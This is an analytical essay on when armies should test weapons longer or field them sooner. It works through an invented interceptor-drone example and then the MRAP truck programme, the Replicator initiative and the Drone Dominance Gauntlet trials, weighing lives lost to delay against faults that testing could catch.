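Suppose an army could field a weapon now or test it for t more months. Let d be the number of lives lost for each month of delay, so that testing costs d × t lives. Let q be the chance that the testing finds a fault that engineers can fix, and h the number of lives that this fault would otherwise cost. On average, testing then saves q × h lives. The army should keep testing if

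q × h > d × t

Only deaths that would not have happened without the weapon belong in h. If a base would otherwise have had no defence, the weapon's failure to stop an attack adds no deaths. The weapon does add deaths if it attacks friendly troops, or if it fails after commanders relied on it and sent other defences elsewhere. Similarly, t should include only the months in which finished weapons are waiting for test results. Tests that run while the factory is still preparing for production add no deaths because they don't delay delivery.

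In this invented example, an army has ordered 3,000 small interceptor drones for 30 bases. Attack drones are killing its soldiers, and the army expects the interceptors to save 12 lives a month. Testers want two more months for 300 test flights, which by the army's estimate would mean 24 more deaths. Engineers think there is a 40 percent chance that the interceptors have a serious fault that appears in about one flight in 200. If they do, the tests would have a 78 percent chance of revealing it. Assuming the engineers could then fix it, q is about 0.3.

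In the first version of the case, the fault is a loose connector that occasionally makes an interceptor fall back onto its own base. The army expects this to kill five people before mechanics find and repair it. Testing would save an average of 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, lives, but the delay would lead to 24 deaths. The army should therefore field the interceptors now and check the connectors as it goes.

In the second version, the fault is in the software, which loses sight of an incoming drone when the sun is low behind the drone. All 3,000 interceptors run the same program, so all of them have the fault. Commanders have moved their older anti-aircraft guns elsewhere because they trust the interceptors. The enemy notices this and attacks all 30 bases at sunset on the same day, killing five people at each, so h is now 150. Testing saves 45 lives on average, while the delay still leads to 24 deaths.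 With these figures, testing saves more lives than the delay loses whenever h is above 80.

A shared fault also makes backups less useful. If two interceptors each have an independent 1-in-200 chance of failing, both will fail about once in 40,000 attempts. With a shared fault, the second fails for the same reason as the first. But testing a single drone can reveal a software fault shared by all 3,000, and engineers can sometimes repair the whole fleet with one update. That lowers h if the army discovers the fault before the enemy has exploited it widely.

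The army could run a shorter round of tests instead of fielding the interceptors immediately or waiting two months. In the invented case, testers who suspected a problem with low sun could fly 20 trials at sunset within a week, a delay that would lead to about three deaths. Testers should start with the tests most likely to prevent large losses for each week of delay, and stop when another week would lead to more deaths than it would prevent.

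RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) made a similar comparison for driverless cars. In one scenario, cars that were 10 percent safer than the average human driver went on sale in 2020 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars arrived in 2040 and saved 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios RAND examined.

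This is a strong argument against demanding perfection. It applies partly to weapons, because they can also improve with use, as Ukraine's drones have. But RAND assumed that the first self-driving cars were already better than human drivers. With a new weapon, testers often don't yet know whether it is better than what the troops already have.

### The cost of delay before a war

The rate of deaths caused by delay, d, is easier to estimate once a war has begun. Commanders know how many soldiers a threat is killing each month, as American commanders did with roadside bombs when they asked for MRAP vehicles. They still have to guess how many of those deaths the new weapon would prevent. If they use the manufacturer's figures, they are relying on claims that the tests were meant to check. If an interceptor stops half as many drones as promised, d is roughly half what those figures imply.

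Before a war, nobody is dying for lack of the weapon, so the case for speed is that having it sooner might deter an attack or help defeat one. The value of deterrence is the reduction in the chance of war multiplied by the deaths the war would cause. For a war that would kill 50,000 people, a reduction of one percentage point saves an expected 500 lives, and a reduction of a tenth of a point saves 50. No intelligence service can reliably tell these two reductions apart. The chance of war could even rise if a rival decided to attack before the weapon arrived in large numbers.

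In the software version of the invented case, two months of testing would save 45 lives on average, so skipping the tests is justified only if d, the number of lives lost per month of delay, is more than 22.5. If the only benefit of fielding the interceptors early were deterring a war that would kill 50,000 people, having them two months earlier would have to reduce the chance of that war by about 1 in 1,100. Almost anyone could persuade themselves of such a small effect, and it would be very hard to prove them wrong.

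An official should therefore ask for the reasoning behind the estimate. A specific warning that an attack may come within weeks is a good reason to hurry, but a general belief that faster weapons programmes deter rivals could justify skipping almost any test in any year. The estimate of h needs the same scrutiny, because many of the deaths from a faulty weapon would also occur only if there was a war. An official who counts a future war when estimating the benefits of speed should also count it when estimating the harm from failure.

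Wojton and colleagues found that programmes rarely had the figures for such a comparison even in ordinary circumstances. Accounting for test costs was inconsistent, and reports often described the benefits without quantifying them. Rough ranges are still useful. If testing is the better choice across the whole plausible range of d, the official does not need a more exact figure.

### A scout and an air-defence system

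A small unarmed scout drone needs much less testing than a weapon that can attack aircraft. If the drone crashes, the unit launches another, so h is low. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon's test safety rules account for the different risk to human life when an uncrewed system fails.

For such a scout, 29 flights without a failure may be enough before troops begin to use it. They would rule out a failure rate of 10 percent, and soldiers would soon learn the rest by using the scout. The main exception is false reports. If artillery fires at whatever the scout identifies, a wrong label can kill people even though the scout carries no weapon, so testers should examine its identification software much more strictly than its motors.

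An air-defence system that chooses its own targets can kill everyone aboard a friendly aircraft with one mistake. If 200 friendly aircraft pass it each day and it wrongly attacks one in 10,000, it will shoot at a friendly aircraft about every 50 days. Testers need about 30,000 passes without an error to rule out a rate that high. They could record that many in 150 days by having the system track real traffic with its launchers disconnected.

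Those passes would be good evidence of how the battery handles ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a war, when damaged aircraft return on unexpected routes, radios fail and enemy missiles arrive at the same time. Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in such conditions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But d can also be very high for air defence, since a city under missile attack may lose many people every night that it waits. With the launchers connected, the battery could start protecting the city long before the 150 days were over, but any mistakes it made during the test could then bring down friendly aircraft.

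## The MRAP vehicles, produced and tested at the same time

The Pentagon had to weigh testing against delay on a very large scale when it bought the Mine-Resistant Ambush-Protected vehicle, or MRAP, a heavy armoured truck with a high, V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a buried bomb away from the people inside. The Humvees that American troops were using in Iraq had flat undersides close to the ground, which caught the blast. To replace them quickly on dangerous missions, the Pentagon relied on concurrency, which means producing and fielding a weapon while still testing it. This worked well for the MRAP, partly because the truck had features that most autonomous weapons lack.

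### The delay before the first contract

South Africa deployed mine-resistant trucks in the 1970s, and American bomb-disposal teams had a few in Iraq from 2003. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) dates the first formal request for large numbers to February 17, 2005, when a Marine commander in Iraq asked for 1,169.

The Marine Corps stopped processing the request that August because its commandant had decided to send Humvees with extra armour. These were the quickest improvement available because factories were already making them, but they still had flat undersides. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that they "did not adequately protect Marines" from bombs exploding underneath, as Stars and Stripes' *Probe* (2008) reported.

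People still disagree about whether officials stalled the request for MRAPs. Gayl (2007), a civilian science adviser to the Marines, reconstructed the history of the request in *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study*. He believed that officials had ignored it to protect money for a lighter vehicle they were developing. Steve Chill, a retired Marine who took part in the decisions, replied that headquarters had considered the request in good time and judged that armoured Humvees met it. Lamb (2017), in *Tell-Tale MRAPS*, called this reasoning "Kafkaesque" because headquarters had downgraded an urgent request and then denied any delay. The inspector general's finding supports the critics on the delay but does not show why it happened. Planners also had honest reasons for doubt. Many expected a short war, and the trucks were too heavy for most of the world's bridges.

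Commanders asked again in May and July 2006, and the Pentagon signed the programme's first contract that November, 21 months after the original request. Testing caused none of that delay. Nearly all the testing was finished about 19 months after the invitation to bid, which also went out in November 2006. If the Marine Corps had invited bids when the original request was made, in February 2005, and kept to the same pace, it could have finished nearly all the tests around September 2006, before the Pentagon signed the first contract. Officials who are told there is no time for tests should therefore ask how long the request waited for approval.

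Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in December 2006, made the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007. He set up a task force of senior decision-makers and gave the programme first claim on scarce materials such as armour steel. According to Lamb, Gates wrote in his memoirs that no senior official, civilian or military, had supported a crash programme. By September the approved number of vehicles had risen from 1,185 to 15,374.

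### Nine suppliers

No manufacturer could build that many alone, so the Marine Corps, which ran the purchase, asked companies for designs that already existed. Early in 2007 it gave contracts to nine of them and ordered four vehicles from each for testing, for a total of $88 million. Later orders depended on price, production capacity and the results of successive tests, according to *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

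One company failed to deliver its test vehicles on time, and another's did not meet the minimum requirements. The Marine Corps ended both contracts. It then ordered 395 vehicles from five of the other seven companies before testing was complete, so that the factories could start work.

The Marine Corps placed its early orders partly on the companies' reputations, and a few months of blast and driving tests showed that it had misjudged two of them. Oshkosh, an experienced maker of military trucks, received an order for 100, but its vehicles failed. Navistar got none of the early orders because its truck seemed risky, with a cab bolted to the chassis instead of a single hull. The truck passed, and Navistar became the largest supplier, with orders for 6,440 vehicles.

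The early orders wasted some money. *Study of the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Program* (Blakeman, Gibbs and Jeyasingam, 2008) counts 160 unusable vehicles, which cost $23 million, while GAO counted 110. The counts probably differ because one failed supplier built only 11 of the 60 vehicles ordered from it. Either way, the loss was about 0.1% of the $22.7 billion Congress had provided by mid-2009, and the other early orders got vehicles delivered sooner.

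### Tests before and during fielding

The main developmental tests took place at Aberdeen, Maryland. According to Blakeman and colleagues, about 90 percent of the first phase tested whether occupants would survive, and 10 percent tested how the vehicle drove. To qualify, a vehicle could have no deficiencies in protection and only minor ones in driving and in the users' trials.

| Test | Dates | What testers checked |
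|---|---|---|
| First developmental phase | March to mid-2007 | Protection at the minimum level, basic driving, and a short trial by one platoon of soldiers and one of Marines |
| Second phase | Spring 2007 to mid-2008 | Protection at the desired level, longer driving, and real radios and other electronics |
| Third phase | Summer 2007 to mid-2008 | Stronger bombs, 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle, electromagnetic pulse and decontamination |
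| Operational tests | October 2007 to June 2008 | Use by ordinary troops on missions like those in Iraq and Afghanistan |

Only the first phase came before most of the fielding, and the two overlapped slightly. The first trucks reached Iraq in April 2007, a month after the phase began. They probably came from Force Protection, which already had a production line and had similar trucks in service in Iraq. Manufacturers had delivered 871 vehicles by the end of September, just before the operational tests started, and 9,121 by May 2008, before the last of those tests finished.

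The programme did not formally drop any of the main stages. The Navy's acquisition chief had ordered it not to skip mandatory steps, and DOT&E approved its test plan. Gansler and colleagues found that it rarely skipped a step entirely, least of all in testing, but often changed their order. The programme bought trucks before it could act on most of the test results. In the first phase, for example, nobody had yet decided which radios and bomb jammers the trucks would carry, so testers loaded the trucks with equivalent weights instead. The first production orders came before anyone had tested the trucks with the actual equipment.

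The changed sequence also affected the decision on full production, which normally waits for operational testing. The programme bought its thousands of trucks through a series of unusually large low-rate orders, and officials were still completing the full-production decision after the factories had finished those trucks. The later tests could therefore do little to influence the orders. This is clear from the order dates, but a list of completed tests alone would make the programme look ordinary.

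Some of the speed came from spending more on testing. The commander at Aberdeen obtained $12 million for its blast ranges and tripled their capacity in about three months. That was about the cost of flying 75 trucks to the war, at roughly $160,000 each. The centre eventually had 58 MRAPs on site, so one team could drive some while another blew up others, instead of having to finish the driving tests first, as with a single prototype. Manufacturers also kept staff there who could start changing a design as soon as a result came in.

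### What GAO and DOT&E found

GAO reported in July 2008 that most vehicles had met the protection requirement in the first phase. But driving tests had revealed problems with reliability, handling and safety in every supplier's vehicles, some of which made trucks unsuitable for certain missions. GAO warned that design changes might require refitting thousands of vehicles already delivered.

The Department of Defense's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* contains DOT&E's assessment from that year. DOT&E found that all six variants were operationally effective and protected their occupants against the threats in the requirement. Two variants, the RG-33L and the RG-31, were not operationally suitable because of low reliability, and the RG-33L was also hard to tow. DOT&E accepted that the urgent need had made rapid fielding necessary, but wrote that the programme had done "minimal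 testing" beforehand, which left "little opportunity to incorporate design modifications" before troops used the vehicles.

The Army's evaluators were more lenient and rated all the variants suitable with limitations. Orders placed with the RG-31's manufacturer rose from 606 in mid-2008 to 1,384 by November 2009. DOT&E's verdict evidently did not stop the buying, though later trucks may have included improvements.

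By July 2009 manufacturers had built 16,204 MRAPs, and 13,848 were in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles*, GAO's Sullivan (2009) told Congress that the schedule and performance had been very good overall. The programme eventually grew to 27,000 vehicles and $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*.

### Faults in service

The height that protected passengers from bombs also made the trucks likely to roll over, especially when a rural roadside gave way under their weight. Rollovers accounted for most MRAP accidents. In 2008, three special forces soldiers drowned in Afghanistan when their vehicle rolled into a river. The military gave drivers more training to avoid rollovers, but it could not remove the cause without lowering the hull.

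The trucks also handled poorly off paved roads, which was a much bigger problem in Afghanistan than in Iraq. The Marine Corps began fitting better suspension to its Cougar trucks at about $160,000 each. It planned to have 1,400 of the refitted trucks in Afghanistan by February 2010, which works out to about $224 million for the new suspension. In June 2009 the Pentagon also ordered a lighter version, the M-ATV, from Oshkosh, the company whose first design had failed.

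Maintenance suffered because the Pentagon had bought from so many suppliers. Each design needed its own parts and procedures, and by late 2009 the programme office estimated that 35 to 40 variants were in use. Manufacturers agreed to train their technicians on competitors' trucks. This seems to have worked, since 97 percent of the fleet in Iraq and 90 percent in Afghanistan was ready for use in November 2009.

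It was therefore reasonable to produce the MRAPs while still testing for these faults. Mechanics could replace a weak suspension, and commanders could keep the trucks off narrow tracks. The first tests had already checked whether the hull protected its passengers, which was the vehicle's main purpose.

### Did the trucks save lives?

Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, put casualties among Americans riding in MRAPs about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. This is close to figures that Lamb gives for 2008, when the casualty rate, counting both injured and killed, was 6 percent in MRAPs and 22 percent in armoured Humvees. That is a reduction of 73 percent. (GAO also uses the figure of 75 percent, but for the share of all casualties that roadside bombs caused.)

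The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) found a much smaller benefit in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, which compared deaths in Army units as their vehicles changed. Replacing light vehicles with medium-armoured ones saved lives in infantry units, at a cost per life that they mostly judged acceptable. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones such as the MRAP did not appreciably reduce deaths. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* quotes their estimate that an MRAP cost $600,000, about three times as much as a medium vehicle.

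In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, a reply to Gayl, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) argued that MRAPs change how soldiers and insurgents behave. They did not dispute that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP. But insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers in safer trucks may take more risks. In their data, armoured and cavalry units with MRAPs used their trucks more and their tanks less. Casualties per attack don't capture these changes, so they measured each unit's total deaths, adjusting for the month, the province and the number of troops.

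Lamb objected that the economists had counted only deaths, not injuries, and that replacing a truckload of experienced soldiers costs more than an MRAP. Gayl criticised the vehicle counts. The economists conceded that some early trucks were missing from the Army's totals, but thought there were too few to change the result. The Pentagon said that classified data proved the trucks' value, but it later revised its own estimate of lives saved. USA Today's *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reported that the 2011 estimate of up to 40,000 had been overstated, and that the new figure was just over 2,000 for Afghanistan.

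Both sides may be largely right. The hull clearly protected people in an explosion, but the effect on total deaths was probably smaller than 73 percent, and the economists' failure to find an effect does not prove there was none. The disagreement matters for any decision about delay. If bombs were causing 100 casualties a month among troops in Humvees, the rates Lamb cites imply about 73 avoidable casualties for each month of delay. The number could be far lower if attackers and drivers changed their behaviour as much as the economists suspected. Gates had to decide before anyone had this evidence, relying on the record of a few trucks and the physics of the hull.

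### Whether the precedent fits an autonomous weapon

Sullivan named four decisions that helped the MRAP succeed and that other programmes might copy: using only proven technology, keeping requirements to a minimum, making suppliers compete and leaving final integration to the government. Sullivan thought programmes in general could not have the MRAP's other two advantages, top priority and almost unlimited money.

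Proven technology is the hardest of the four to reproduce. At a February 2008 hearing, a Marine general in charge of the purchase called the MRAP "principally an off-the-shelf system" (House Armed Services Committee, *Budget Request on Overview for the United States Marine Corps*, 2009). Hicks admired Gates's example and launched the Replicator drone initiative as deputy defense secretary, but she and Sherman concede that the MRAP "did not integrate emerging technology". New software for choosing targets is an emerging technology, even if the rest of the drone is proven.

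A short test is also stronger evidence about a hull than about target-selection software. A hull that deflects a certain charge in Maryland will very probably deflect the same charge in Iraq. Insurgents did adapt to better armour, but they needed bigger bombs or charges that could pierce it, whereas an enemy may be able to fool the software with plywood decoys.

Minimal requirements worked for the MRAP because its main task, keeping passengers alive in an explosion, was simple to state and test. A truck that met this requirement but broke down often was still useful. An autonomous drone's main task might be to find and hit tanks, but a drone that did this well could also attack ambulances. A programme can safely drop requirements for range or speed, but not the requirement to avoid attacking the wrong targets. The programme can make that requirement easier to meet by narrowing the weapon's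 use, for instance to shooting down incoming drones over a fenced base where no friendly aircraft fly.

Competition between manufacturers transfers better to autonomous weapons. Small drones are cheap, so an army could easily buy a few from each of nine companies and order more from those that did well. With several designs in use, a software fault would also be less likely to affect the whole fleet. But the army would need to test well enough to distinguish good software from bad. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 flights without a failure for each design, or 2,691 for all nine. Companies that saw each result immediately, as the truck makers did, might also tune their software to the test range. The army would need to keep some test scenes secret and repeat its regression tests for every version it bought.

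The trucks arrived without radios, jammers or navigation equipment because the government was responsible for installing them. A Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, fitted this equipment in 27 main configurations and checked that the devices did not interfere with one another. By March 2008 it was processing 276 trucks a week. This approach suited trucks because a new radio hardly affects how the hull deflects a blast. In an autonomous weapon, a different camera or processor can change what the software recognises, so the government would have to test the whole system again. It could do this only if its contracts gave it enough access to the software and enough engineers who understood it.

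Autonomous weapons have one advantage over the MRAP, because a software update can sometimes fix the whole fleet at once. This makes producing and testing them at the same time more attractive when users can notice faults quickly and survive them. It helps much less when a fault causes the weapon to attack friendly troops the first time it appears.

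## Replicator and later US drone programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to give American forces thousands of attritable drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. (Attritable means cheap enough that the user can afford to lose the system in action.) Replicator was mainly meant to deter China from starting a war in the Pacific, whereas the MRAP programme supplied forces already at war. By most accounts Replicator missed its deadline, largely for reasons that had little to do with testing. It is much harder to tell how well the Pentagon tested the systems that did arrive.

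### The promise of August 2023

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, which set the deadline at the end of August 2025. Hicks and Sherman explain in their insiders' history that commanders in the Pacific wanted such systems soon. But there were also two years to fill before a new budget could take over, and Hicks wanted a quick success to persuade people who had grown cynical about reform. The deadline was therefore partly a management device. Missing it by a month would embarrass the Pentagon, but nobody could say how many people, if any, would die because of the delay.

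Hicks announced the initiative before choosing any systems. A small team had checked that the existing budget included enough nearly finished systems to make the target plausible, and had kept the plan from most of the Pentagon so that nobody could weaken it. The military services then nominated candidates. Some of their leaders wanted more market research first, but Hicks approved the first group in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. The Pentagon named a few of the systems the following May and began deliveries a few weeks later.

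This order of events probably sped up the choice, because officials could no longer argue about whether to have such a programme. But Hicks had also set the delivery date before anyone knew which systems would need testing. A munition already in production might need a few weeks of extra trials, while a new underwater drone might need a year or more.

Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists a request to move $300 million from other 2023 programmes, $200 million that Congress provided for 2024, and a request for $500 million for 2025. Hicks did not have the nearly unlimited wartime money that paid for the MRAP.

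### Was it concurrency?

In a speech a year after the launch, Hicks said that the Pentagon was running steps in parallel that it normally took one after another. She said this was different from "concurrency", such as building fighter jets before the design is done. Her examples of parallel work were mostly approvals. A combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service would normally confirm in turn that a system met a need, passing a memo from office to office. For Replicator, they confirmed it together on a secure call. Meanwhile, other staff were looking for money, checking how many systems the factories could build and finding contracts the Pentagon could use.

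None of this removes a test. A programme that saves a year on memos could use some of that time for trials. Hicks was also probably right, in her sense of the word, about the best-known Replicator system, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600. This loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles until its operator finds a target, was in production before Replicator began.

But a finished design can still reach troops before its tests are over, as the MRAP did, and in that sense Replicator looks at least partly concurrent. Hicks approved the second group of systems in the summer of 2024, after deliveries from the first group had begun. The second group emphasised software that would let different drones and boats communicate and work together. The Pentagon had not yet selected that software when the first deliveries began, so testers could hardly have tried the two together beforehand. Hicks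 also reported that summer that the first units were learning from operating the systems, which is useful but comes after delivery.

The Pentagon appears not to have published any test report showing how thoroughly Replicator's systems were tested. It kept most of the systems secret so that China could not study them. That is a reasonable precaution for a weapon's range or radio frequencies, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a system passed a hard test or never had one. Hicks and Sherman describe funding, contracts and publicity in detail but give no trial results. They mention the testing community mainly as one of many groups that could delay a programme by saying no.

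The most worrying gap is in testing against jamming. A month before Replicator's deadline, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms could not get access to ranges where they could refine their products in conditions they might face in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms and Replicator's coordinator, was trying to change that. About three-quarters of the more than 30 companies with Replicator contracts were not traditional defence suppliers. Some may have used government ranges, but many probably had only limited early testing against jamming.

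### How autonomous were the systems?

The Pentagon used "autonomous" more loosely in Replicator than in its directive. A Switchblade 600 can fly itself, but its operator chooses the target and can call off the attack, so it is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon also confirmed that Replicator includes Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, small aircraft used mainly for scouting, and Anduril's Altius-600, which can carry different payloads. None of these necessarily meets the directive's definition, although some of the secret systems may.

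The coordinating software was the more ambitious part. The Pentagon selected seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control, and one official said it should let systems collaborate "to create lethal effects" against changing threats. If such software assigns targets to a group of drones by itself, testing the group is a much larger job than testing each drone. Two drones could both work perfectly and still attack the same vehicle while a third heads for a friendly one. The Congressional Research Service expected that swarming, in which uncrewed systems coordinate without an operator directing each one, would need further advances in artificial intelligence or communications.

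The public evidence mostly shows the Pentagon quickly buying semi-autonomous and scouting systems while looking for software that might make them more autonomous. It does not show that Replicator fielded hundreds, let alone thousands, of autonomous weapons.

### What had arrived by the deadline

Hicks said in January 2025, in her last major speech as deputy secretary, that Replicator was "on track to meet our stated goal". A former military official at DIU later said that by June 2025, when the official left, the Pentagon had delivered only hundreds of systems, with thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service also cites a former defence official for the figure of hundreds, quite possibly the same person, so the two reports may not be independent. Many of the systems delivered were apparently Switchblades.

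Hicks could have been right in January if she meant that contracts and production plans were on schedule. She and Sherman write that they do not know whether the Pentagon reached its goal by the end of August or, if it missed, why. The Wall Street Journal cited delays that September when it reported that the work had moved to a different group. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands, which does not mean that it had fielded them.

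These statements all give numbers of systems, but none gives the share that worked. Under a promise of "multiple thousands", officials get credit for each drone delivered, whether or not it can navigate through jamming.

Members of Congress complained that they had trouble finding out even what the Pentagon was buying. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an inquiry in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service suggested that lawmakers consult the inquiry's conclusions on whether the systems had enough range for the Pacific and could cope with its weather.

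Several causes of the shortfall are better documented than too much testing or the failure of hurried systems.

Hicks had designed Replicator to work within the normal budget process, but that process broke down. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget almost six months late, three months after Hicks had chosen the first systems. For 2025 it passed no regular defence budget, and a stopgap law largely held spending to the previous year's pattern. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could meet a schedule like Replicator's only in very limited circumstances, and outside the normal rules.

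Some of the weapons may also have been poorly chosen. The original Switchblade 600 has a range of about 40 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so troops would have to launch it from Taiwan or from a ship or aircraft already close by. The weapon could pass every test in its specification and still be a poor fit for much of the Pacific. Hicks needed systems that were nearly ready, which were not always the most useful ones for the theatre.

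Industry also limited these programmes. In the Carnegie Endowment's study of military AI, Steckler divides the obstacles into eight groups, one of which is testing, and argues that even a major war would not remove them all. American companies depend heavily on Chinese parts for small drones, and building alternatives takes time however urgent the need is.

Reporters also described technical failures, including collisions between Navy drone boats and failed tests of Anduril systems. More trials might have revealed some of these faults sooner. But no public evidence shows that testing delayed most of the missing systems. As with the MRAP, much of the delay came before or outside the tests, so skipping more tests would probably have saved little time. Testers could have flown any examples the services already owned while budget officials waited for Congress.

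### Drone Dominance and its competitions

Hegseth's Drone Dominance Program is more open about its trials. It began in 2025, and DIU runs it. Its budget is $1.1 billion over two years, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. The programme aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly one-way attack drones that destroy themselves on impact. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, and the winners receive orders.

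| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Fort Benning, Georgia, from February 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, late summer 2026 |
| Field | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 designs |
| Main missions | Stationary targets at 2.5 to 10 km, and one in an urban setting | Deep strike and close-quarters battle |
| Jamming | None in the distance missions | Planned as part of the second phase |
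| Reported range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 designs flown at long distance reached 15 km |
| Planned purchase | About 30,000 drones | About 60,000 drones |

Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the first-round missions and an optional night strike that did not count towards the ranking. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, evaluators scored how accurately each drone struck, how long it took to set up and how long it took to locate the target. Military operators with about two hours' training then said whether the drone was ready for battle.

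Those operators are a strength of the competition. A soldier new to a drone will show whether a unit could use it better than the company's own pilot, who can make an awkward drone look easy to fly. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that about 60 operators took part and that answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with all the other data. Operators may be good judges, or they may have liked the drones they had just seen hit the target. Either way, they could judge the drones only in the conditions they had tried. The organisers accepted that weather and differences between operators had added noise to the results.

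Skycutter, a British company working with Ukraine's SkyFall, won the first round with 99.3 points. DefenseScoop (2026) put it about 12 points ahead of Neros, the American company in second place. The winning drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable (Axios, *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026), so radio jamming cannot cut that link, but a pilot still steers it. Its score is therefore strong evidence that a piloted drone can perform well, but provides almost no evidence about software that chooses its own targets.

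The published scoring also has no category for attacking the wrong target. This is understandable while pilots choose the targets, but it will be a serious omission if later drones choose their own. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* reports that officials wanted more sophisticated autonomy in the second phase. A competition for such drones would need decoys, friendly vehicles and civilian cars on the range, and would have to deduct points heavily for hitting friendly vehicles or civilian cars.

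Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes plans to add electronic warfare to the second round and require batteries and motors made outside China. The results were better than in the first round, but the main comparison is imprecise. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, quotes officials as saying that each design tested at long distance "made it to 15 km", which could be true of a design that arrived only once in several attempts. The officials did not give the share of flights that arrived, which commanders need to know.

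Operators flew 1,858 sorties in the second round, an average of about 81 for each design. If a design completed 81 independent flights without a failure, testers could rule out failure rates above about 3.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, which would be respectable for a cheap drone. But the flights covered different missions and distances, so each design made fewer flights under any one condition, and the public ranking does not list each design's failures.

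The Pentagon could afford more testing, because low prices make it easier to destroy drones in tests as well as to lose them in battle. The programme's budget works out at no more than $5,500 for each of the 200,000 drones. Flying 299 to destruction, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 if none failed, would cost about $1.6 million. Doing this for ten winning designs would cost about $16 million, or 5 percent of the price of the 60,000 drones that the Pentagon plans to buy after the second round. The same test would have been much more expensive for Replicator. If $1 billion had bought 3,000 systems, at an average of about $333,000 each, destroying 299 would have used up a tenth of the budget.

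The warhead goes through a separate process. In a contest for explosive payloads, the Drone Dominance Program offered to help companies complete the services' joint weapons safety review and obtain limited safety releases, but it did not guarantee approval. A drone's ranking is therefore not evidence that its fuse is safe to handle.

Deliveries have been slower than planned, mainly because motors, batteries, chips and other parts that meet the American ban on Chinese components have been scarce. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order tracker had been delivered by late August. The contracts had called for all of them within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three of the 11 companies had finished.

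The tracker listed all the drones delivered by three companies, including Skycutter, as awaiting inspection. Inspectors may have found problems, or the paperwork may have been slow. If a shortage leads a company to change the motor or the navigation chip to keep production moving, the drone that troops receive is not quite the one that operators flew in the competition. Buyers should then repeat at least the tests that the new part could affect.

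Officials planned a smaller October 2026 round for drones that drop bombs. The third Gauntlet should come about six months after the second, and the fourth and last about six months after that. This schedule is better than a single deadline because a company that fails one round can fix its drone and try again.

### From Replicator to a new command

Replicator continued after August 2025. The Pentagon moved its first part to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division under US Special Operations Command. The second part, which Hicks's team had started in 2024 to defend bases against small drones, went to Joint Interagency Task Force 401. In December the head of US forces in the Pacific said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that troops were exercising with it in secure places. Those exercises may be producing the realistic trial results that outsiders have not seen.

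On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put both groups under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. The manager also oversees DIU, according to the Pentagon announcement reproduced in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The largest aircraft and ship programmes stay with the services. The department had asked for $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms in its latest budget, more than 50 times what Replicator cost.

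*Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the manager decides whether a programme moves from one stage to the next and can stop any system from reaching the field. The manager could use those powers to hold back a drone that fails its tests. But the manager's main task is to deliver drones faster, and fewer independent testers remain to object. Scanlon notes that the 2025 cuts left DOT&E with 30 of its 126 civilian jobs, and that GAO found it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the fast buying pathways.

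Three months later Hegseth announced another reorganisation, a new command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). As of early December 2026 it was still a plan. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and in October Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that its start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

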